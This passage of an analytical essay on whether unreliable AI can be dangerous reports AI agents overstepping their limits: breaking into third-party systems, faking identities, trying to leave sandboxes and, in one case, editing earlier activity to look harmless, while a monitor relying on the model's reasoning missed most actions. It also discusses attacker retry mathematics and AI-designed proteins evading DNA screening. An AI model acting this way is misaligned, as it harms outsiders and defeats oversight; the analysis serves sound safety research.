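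In that account, the agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, which is closer to pursuing a wrong goal than to misjudging a situation. The account doesn't depend on their mistaking the real world for a simulation. An experiment by Anthropic fits this explanation. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of the company's production models targeted Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs.

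Meta's case was more like Anthropic's. A testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI incidents had different causes but were alike in that "they weren't being monitored".

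However, an overseer who relies on a model's explanation of what it is doing can repeat the model's mistake. The 737 MAX pilots, by contrast, had their own view of the aircraft. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The company's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

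### Do newer models judge better?

Anthropic also built simulated tests to see how often its models would repeat this behavior. In one, models could find the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In another, models worked on ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without pushing at the edge of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in.

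| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the hacking test, though, they are no better than most of the older models, so the improvement there is mainly a return to normal after Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The sandbox results show a more convincing trend of improvement.

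The rates are uncertain. Another AI model ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised them. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake, and this time that was correct. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations would be harmless if it could always tell them from reality, but Mythos 5 had failed to do that. Conversely, a model may behave well because it suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models' better results come from improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

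If these rates held on a single version of the hacking test, Mythos 5's misbehavior would count as mostly systematic and Opus 5's as mostly accidental by the error measure in the "Hot Mess" paper, although both models were trying to find the flag.

Newer models from other companies haven't always behaved better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their permitted target, which is good reason not to trust either test as a general measure of judgment.

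### Skill at getting through, skill at knowing where you are

Someone who thinks brittleness is dangerous can cite these incidents as a clear example. The models' judgment failed when conditions differed from those of their training, and this harmed strangers. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. If so, that conclusion had nearly always been right during training, much as the coin in CoinRun had always been at the end of the level.

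That explanation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic found no definitive root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training. Anthropic regrets one decision that it now thinks probably contributed to the model's behavior. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the second because employees found it much more usable.

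A defender of the safety argument can answer that these models were quite competent. On its way to PyPI, Mythos 5 met obstacles that nobody had planned, and it got past them over many hours without help. A brittle system would have given up at the first sign-up page or kept repeating the same failed steps. On this view, the incidents support the argument's second premise, since the models could do harm only because they coped well with the unexpected.

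This argument is strong, but it is easy to exaggerate how inventive the models were. Anthropic reports that the break-ins used basic methods and exploited no complex weaknesses. Much of the work was familiar to a model with extensive training in hacking and in using websites, even if the combination was new.

"Doing well in novel situations" involves two abilities, getting past unfamiliar obstacles and understanding the situation, including what it permits. Separating them resolves most of the disagreement. The models needed considerable skill at getting past obstacles to do the harm, but they did it because they understood their situation poorly. The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, because a system can do damage in a novel situation while badly misunderstanding it.

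METR (2026) saw a milder version of this gap in June, before any of these incidents became public. Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and prioritized information poorly on an open-ended research task. More capable models also don't always show better judgment. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's simulations despite nearly perfect scores on unfamiliar puzzles.

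The intrusions did real but local damage, including stolen credentials, copied user data and at least one deleted account. Anthropic reports that the two organizations it could reach at first hadn't noticed the intrusions. These cases add little to the case against version A, because the earlier accidents did far worse harm and had already refuted it.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, which matters for version B. But the models spent hours trying to find the flag regardless of whose computers they broke into, which nobody had intended. Whether this was a wrong goal or a right one without proper limits is partly a question of wording. The harm was too small to refute version B, but the incidents undermine one reason for believing it, that a system with unreliable judgment would be too erratic to pursue anything damaging for long.

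These incidents do little to weaken Version C. A model that mistakes the world for an exercise would struggle to take it over and has little reason to hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. In the British test, however, AISI found that after someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's malicious code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

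## How retrying and checking make up for unreliability

Most of Claude Mythos 5's attempts to get past PyPI's sign-up checks failed, but the failures stopped mattering once one attempt worked. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if each failure sets the system back. Often it does so very little, because the scaffold around a model can run it again, test its answers, compare them and throw away the bad ones.

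### One success or an unbroken run

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − p)^k, where ^ means "to the power of". So:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success on every try = p^k

| Chance per try | Tries | At least one success | Success every time |
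| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 100 | 87% | Practically zero |

A system that succeeds once in 50 tries would be useless for answering customers' questions, because each customer needs a correct answer. If the same system can try 100 times to break into a computer network, it will probably get in.

The first formula also applies to accidents. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a database on each job, it has about an 86% chance of deleting at least one over 20,000 jobs.

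Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retrying less effective than the table suggests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt the same software repairs repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 30 attempts at each would have solved more than 99% of them. Evidently it had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others.

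METR's tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Retrying helps an agent a lot if each attempt at any task has a 10% chance of success, but not at all if the agent always solves the same tenth of the tasks.

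### How errors accumulate over a long task

If every step of a task has to go right, even a small error rate per step makes a long task likely to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and almost no chance of completing 10,000.

Toby Ord turned this into a simple model of how AI agents fail. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with a half-life *h*:

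chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, tasks must be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99% they must be about a seventieth as long, which is less than a minute in this example.

The model fitted the data roughly. It predicts that tasks an agent has an 80% chance of completing are about a third as long as those it has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were about a quarter as long, at 15 minutes compared with 59. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the usual gap at four to six times. Ord read the approximate fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents were bad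 at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It has an extra number, the shape, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The shape was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the two models give very different predictions:

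| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (shape 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The newer curve predicts that the agent is less reliable on short tasks than the constant rate does, which is worse for an employer who wants near-certainty on them. But it also gives the agent a much better chance at long tasks, which is worse for anyone counting on unreliability for safety. In 50 independent tries at a ten-hour task, the agent would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 5% under the constant rate.

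That calculation only works if the agent has a 6% chance on each try. Zhao shows that the same curve would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate and some tasks were easier than others. The agent might then complete a few easy ten-hour tasks nearly every time and have almost no chance at the rest. METR's unanimous runs suggest that this explains at least part of the curve.

Zhao also found that the open model Qwen3-8B did worse on the same steps when they were the start of a longer task. The task was a chain of simple sums. The model got the first 24 right in 87% of runs when there were only 24, and in 72% when the same sums were the first half of a chain of 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

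Other studies disagree about the shape of the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster than a constant rate would predict, citing a model that completed 22% of long tasks instead of the predicted 33%. But averaged over its ten models, success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate would predict roughly 34%.

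The disagreement may arise partly because mistakes cause further mistakes, and some environments make them easier to correct. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Coding agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because a program that doesn't work produces an error message. Agents that operated a computer through its ordinary interface noticed their errors more often but got stuck, because they received no such feedback. An agent's environment therefore partly determines how long it can keep working.

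### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme form of error-catching on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Language models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

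Their scaffold, called MAKER, does three things:

1. It makes a separate call to the model for every move. The model sees only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so a long history can't confuse it.
2. It asks for the same move several times and counts the answers as votes. Voting continues until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to come from a confused model.

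To see why voting works so well, take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. When the right answer wins, it has received *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and for a task of *s* steps:

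chance of no errors = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose the model gets each step right 99% of the time, so (1 − p)/p is about 0.0101. Over a million steps:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | About 1 in 10^4365 |
| 2 | About 1 in 10^44 |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 99% |

The improvement is so abrupt because each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at any given step about 99 times less likely. A task 100 times as long therefore needs a lead only about one vote larger. Reaching a lead of four takes only just over four calls per step on average.

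Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that wasn't designed for long reasoning. Its error rate was much lower than 1%, so a lead of three votes was enough. The system made all million-odd moves without an error, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

For the safety argument, measuring a model's reliability therefore doesn't establish the reliability of a system built from it. GPT-4.1-mini was no better at the puzzle than before, and alone it would have failed almost immediately.

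A large limitation of the experiment, however, is that the researchers put the winning strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to apply it. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes working out a plan and dividing it into steps. Another limitation is that a small program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, while nobody knows how to divide many other tasks into tiny steps with clear answers. The researchers report promising early results from a version in which the agents divide up the task themselves, but only for multiplying large numbers.

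They also suggest that the method could make AI safer, because an agent that sees only one small step has little opportunity to cause harm and is easier to audit. That seems right when the people running the system want to audit it. But someone with a harmful plan could divide it into small steps too, and each step might look harmless on its own.

### What retrying and voting depend on

**For retrying to work, somebody or something has to recognize a success.** In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models keep submitting answers to the same questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points if they didn't. The 9.3-point figure overstates the gain, because it counts right answers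 that the model later abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of their tests.

Hacking and programming provide this feedback automatically, since a break-in either works or doesn't. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak. On AISI's hacking tasks, with a computing budget of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours.

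Those gains come from longer attempts as well as fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. The ten runs solved 61% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for the single run, but they barely helped on difficult mathematics, where short runs ended too soon. Newer models generally gained less from starting again because they made better use of a single long run.

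AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that about 8% of the tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million. If a hacking agent succeeds in 2% of $10 runs, each success costs $500 on average, which is cheap for a break-in. Returns diminish, since each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in simulated attacks on a corporate network (32 steps) and an industrial control system (7 steps).

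Retrying may not make up for unreliability if the check is faulty. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker will accept 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time, however often the model tries.

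*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that the wrong answers of stronger models pass a fixed check more often than those of weaker models. It also found that adding more AI judges can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

**Retrying helps only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason.** Using different models helps less than one might expect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, so no method that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8%. Shared failures were more than twice as common as predicted by the usual measure, which compares models in pairs, though 17 cases give only a rough estimate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer,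 and that more accurate models do so more.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%. Like the averaging in the "Hot Mess" paper, voting removes scattered errors but makes a consistent error more certain.

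Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini made nearly every move correctly but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. With one call per move and voting, it solved a 143-move version in 76% of runs but a 168-move version in only 16%. The same method had handled a million easy steps, but a few hard ones made it usually fail on a puzzle of fewer than 200.

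The researchers then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, which raised the success rate on the 168-move version to 56%. Different models also struggled with different moves. A consistent error can therefore block one method while another still works.

**Retrying helps only if each try has some chance of success.** McFadyen and colleagues found that most failed runs on three of their tests ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured is therefore an advantage, because an agent that sometimes succeeds at a task can benefit from retrying.

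**Retrying works only if a failed attempt leaves another attempt possible.** A coding agent can usually restore the previous version of a program, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database can't start again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) concludes that without checks and a way to undo actions, small errors can end a long run. Being unable to undo a mistake limits what a system can achieve by retrying, but it doesn't limit the harm that the mistake itself does.

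### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

Security specialists often say that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. For example, if a defense has a 98% chance of stopping each attack, the chance that it stops all of 100 independent attacks is 0.98^100, or about 13%. An unreliable AI system that can keep attacking would therefore be dangerous.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared what AI agents gain from a larger budget in attack and defense. The attack tasks were 39 hacking challenges, and the defense tasks were 31 questions about past break-ins, which the agents answered by searching security logs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56% of the hacking challenges for less than $0.80 each and 74% when it could spend up to $2.10. On the defense tasks, doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its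 score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

This is weak evidence of an attacker's advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% on defense at the lower budget, so it had little room to improve, and GPT-5.5 gained more from a larger budget on defense than on attack. Some models also got about half the points on the defense questions without seeing any logs, perhaps because the answers were in their training data. The defense questions also asked what had happened in an old break-in, which is quite different from stopping a new one.

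A bigger problem with the argument is that it treats failed attacks as free. In practice, a failure may alert the defender, who can then block the attacker. Let *q* be the chance that the defender notices a failed try and puts an end to the attack. Each try then has three possible results:

- it succeeds, with probability p;
- it fails and the defender stops the attack, with probability (1 − p)q;
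- it fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the attacker tries again.

Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the chance that success comes before detection depends on the other two:

chance of success before detection = p/(p + (1 − p)q)

This is the same arithmetic as for the faulty checker. At a success rate of 2% per try, it gives:

| Chance of noticing a failed try (q) | Chance that the attacker succeeds first |
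| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% |

Even a defender who catches only one in 20 failed attempts will usually stop this attacker. Roughly, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting through only if each try is more likely to succeed than to be caught. Unreliability offers some protection here, but only because someone is monitoring the system. The same agent would eventually get through an unmonitored one.

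The percentages in the table are only illustrations. Real defenders can miss even a successful attack, and some of the organizations that Claude models broke into did. Warnings also don't help if nobody reads them, as happened with the error emails at Knight Capital.

One detection may not stop a determined attacker either, since an AI system could continue from another account or as another copy. If the defender has to catch the system three times to stop it, the system's chance of success at *q* = 5% rises from 29% to 64%. But a defender who learns from the first detection can fix the weakness the attacker was exploiting, which lowers *p* for every copy.

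In an attack with several stages, the attacker has to succeed at every stage, while the defender has to catch it only once. If the attacker has a 29% chance of succeeding at each of five stages before being detected, its chance of completing all five is about 0.2%.

The attacker's best way to overcome unreliability is to practise in private. If the target uses common software, the attacker can install a copy, fail thousands of times unobserved, and then use only the method that worked. Suppose this raises its success rate on the real target from 2% to 90% per try. With the same 5% chance of detection after each failure, its chance of getting through all five stages rises from 0.2% to 97%. The protection that unreliability offers therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker can rehearse, which is possible for a break-in but not for a world takeover.

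## Dangers that need skill in only one domain

An attacker can rehearse a break-in because it takes one kind of skill, used on one kind of target. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay from the AI news site Transformer, argues that some much worse harms may also depend on a single skill. Because AI progress is uneven, the essay argues, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. Its main example is an expert with bad intentions who uses a model with powerful biological skills to develop a new weapon.

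Transformer argues against version A, the claim that a brittle system can do no serious harm. It does not dispute version C, because it concedes that loss of control does depend on artificial general intelligence.

Transformer also writes that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly". That is true, but a toddler has no dangerous skill, so the danger comes entirely from access to the gun. The expert with the biological model better illustrates the danger of skill in one domain, but that example includes a very capable human.

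### Toxic molecules and disguised proteins

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company invited to speak at a Swiss arms control conference about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Its model invented molecules and scored them, normally with a penalty for predicted toxicity. As Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a team led by Fabio Urbina made the model reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

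This model was extremely narrow and could not hold a conversation or buy a chemical. Its training data had not included these nerve agents, so it did handle some novelty, but only within its one domain.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment didn't establish that the new ones were toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review, therefore limits the result to how easily people can redirect such a model and how many candidates it then produces. That seems right, although the known weapons on the list suggest that the predictions had some accuracy. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the researchers also worried about the next step, making the molecules, because they considered commercial chemical synthesis poorly regulated.

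The closest equivalent in biology is a study of the software that companies making DNA to order use to compare orders with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software would miss them. The existing software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then helped develop and install patches, after which the software caught an average of 97% of the versions that looked most likely to work.

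The test was done entirely on computers, so it did not show whether the disguised proteins would function. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* addressed this with laboratory tests of harmless proteins. Rewritten proteins often had the right predicted shape but did not necessarily keep their activity, and current tools could not reliably produce proteins that both stayed active and evaded detection. Finding out which designs worked took a lot of time, skill and money.

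A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), found that the patched software would probably still catch a determined adversary who used current design tools, but would fail if those tools could make working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, which gives them an interest in the result, but they also state plainly that the present method will eventually stop working.

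### The laboratory as a barrier

Having a design is far from having a weapon. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* places access to DNA at the far end of a long chain of events in any breach. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, write that an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often a lack of skill, followed by a lack of knowledge.

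*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run in the summer of 2025, of how much AI helps with this obstacle. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the safety filters off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either group any techniques, but participants could try each task as often as they liked.

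| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Kept a cell culture growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents four of 77 people and five of 76, so AI made no detectable difference to whether people finished the whole sequence. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users had a lower opinion of their models at the end than in the second week.

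With so few successes, however, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results are therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

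Bad advice was a large part of the problem, along with poor laboratory technique. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis implied that nearly everyone in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials had chosen correctly, and that only about 21% of them then succeeded at the bench. But only about half had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, and about 41% of that half succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others. Better models should therefore help novices more than the trial suggests, though nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial to show how much.

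Some of the barrier remains for current models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 interpreted the earlier experiments well, but their choices met only about 41% of the criteria that the researchers had drawn from each laboratory's decision. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists similarly say they use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

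Experts may also be a greater concern than novices. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, points out that the trial addressed only one threat, a beginner attempting work they otherwise couldn't do, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. Experts already have the practical skills and can tell good advice from bad. Lack of knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle even for beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI could match or outperform experts on biology tasks done at a computer, although it had only 57 participants, most of whom did just one task.

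### Hacking without a laboratory

Hacking is done in software, so it requires no physical laboratory work. AISI found that the best models can already complete long hacking tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, cites growing evidence from AI companies that malicious actors and groups linked to governments use AI tools to assist their attacks. Models did more than assist in test intrusions that summer, working for many hours without human help after receiving their instructions.

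These models are poor examples of narrow competence, though, because they can also write essays and solve unfamiliar puzzles. They show that a system with bad judgment can hack well, but not that a system that can only hack would be dangerous. A program with almost no abilities provides better evidence for the second claim.

### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm contained no AI. It had a few methods of breaking in, could not invent new ones, and worked on only two types of computer.

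Morris later explained that he had wanted to expose weak security and had meant the worm to go unnoticed. Too many copies would slow a computer down, so the worm checked whether the computer already had one. Morris expected that administrators might fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven, which was far too often to keep copies from building up.

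A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every computer within reach already has one copy, and each copy checks one computer per round. Each round then adds one new copy for every seven that exist, so the total grows by a factor of 8/7:

copies per computer after n rounds = (8/7)^n

The number of copies doubles about every five rounds and passes 1,000 after 52. Some copies of the real worm shut themselves down, which slowed the growth, but not enough.

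The worm made thousands of computers unusable. The usual figure is a rough guess of 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping the worm, but the congested network delayed their message until it was too late to help. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

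The worm was extremely brittle, but this barely slowed it down, because failing on some computers didn't stop it from spreading to the many others where its methods worked. Its brittleness did help the people fighting it, because it couldn't adapt when programmers took it apart and distributed fixes within days. A program that could find new weaknesses by itself would have been much harder to stop. So a self-spreading program can do widespread damage without broad competence, but it probably needs more competence to keep doing damage once people fight back.

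The harm was modest by later standards, partly because so little depended on the internet in 1988. A program with the same fault that was no more capable could do far more damage today if it spread through hospitals or power companies.

### Persuasion

Someone who can persuade people can get them to use their skills on the persuader's behalf, so persuasion might seem the most dangerous single skill. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) built on a prediction by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that software would one day take any conclusion and produce the most convincing arguments for it. Kokotajlo asked in the subtitle whether this could lead to "AI takeover without AGI or agency", but forecast something much milder. Kokotajlo, who labelled the essay speculation, expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve as well, leaving people somewhat worse at working out together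 what is true.

In a comment under the essay, Kokotajlo later called that part of the title a mistake, though he still saw a sense in which it could be right. If a movement used such tools on its own members, became steadily more fanatical, and conquered everyone else, an AI system that was neither general nor an agent would have shaped what the conquerors wanted. But Kokotajlo acknowledged that people would do all the planning and strategic thinking, and he considered this at best an unusual case of AI takeover.

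This case is too unusual to count against version C. If the members of a movement hold the power, people have taken over from other people, however bad their reasons. The case is a warning about what AI could do to politics, but it doesn't support the idea that a system with one skill could rule anyone.

There is already experimental evidence of this skill. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. Transformer also suggests that GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness may have played a significant role in several suicides. This evidence supports only a possible link, because it is very hard to establish what caused a suicide.

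### Is the person part of the system?

A defender of the safety argument can fairly reply that, in most of these examples, someone competent was doing the rest of the work.

| Case | What the system supplies | What people supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic molecules | Candidate designs | The reversed goal, the materials, the manufacture, and solutions to every problem on the way |
| Disguised proteins | Rewritten sequences | The choice of protein, the DNA order, the laboratory work and the testing |
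| Hacking by current models | The methods, most of the planning, and ways around many obstacles | The task, the computers and the budget |
| Morris worm | Fast, automatic copying | The methods and the plan, both fixed in advance; nothing once it was spreading |
| Persuasion tools | Convincing arguments | The conclusion to promote, the strategy and the action |

On this view, the danger comes from a person and a tool together, and together they are broadly competent. A chemist with a molecule generator can deal with a failed reaction or a suspicious supplier. The second premise, that serious harm requires doing well in novel situations, would therefore still be true.

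The reply describes most of the cases correctly, but it saves the second premise by changing its subject. If that premise is about the person and the tool together, the first premise has to be too, and then it is false, because a chemist with a good model doesn't do badly in novel situations. If both premises are about the tool alone, the second is false, because the tool can contribute without broad competence. Either way, the tool's brittleness doesn't make it safe to hand out.

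The objection does identify what people should measure, which is how much the tool adds to what its users could do already:

extra successes = number of people who try × (chance with the tool − chance without it)

As a hypothetical example, if a tool raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 1,000 novices, it adds one success on average. If it raises the chance from 10% to 30% for each of ten experts, it adds two. A trial with novices could miss the first effect and would not measure the second. The LabBench hints also suggest that an expert could get much more from the same model, because an expert is more likely to know which hint to give.

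The objection applies only partly to the Morris worm. Morris supplied a great deal beforehand, but he could not control the worm once he released it, and most of the damage came from something he had not foreseen.

### Which of these could happen by accident?

Transformer's essay covers both deliberate misuse and unintended misbehavior, but its catastrophic examples are mainly of misuse. Bengio and colleagues separate the two, listing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions.

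**The evidence on chemistry and biology is almost all about misuse.** Urbina's team deliberately reversed the model's goal, Wittmann's team tried to evade the screening, and the laboratory trial modelled a person trying to acquire dangerous skills. None of this suggests that a drug-design model would design nerve agents unprompted. A programmer could reverse the scoring by mistake, but this would cause harm only if a chemist then made one of the molecules without noticing what it was.

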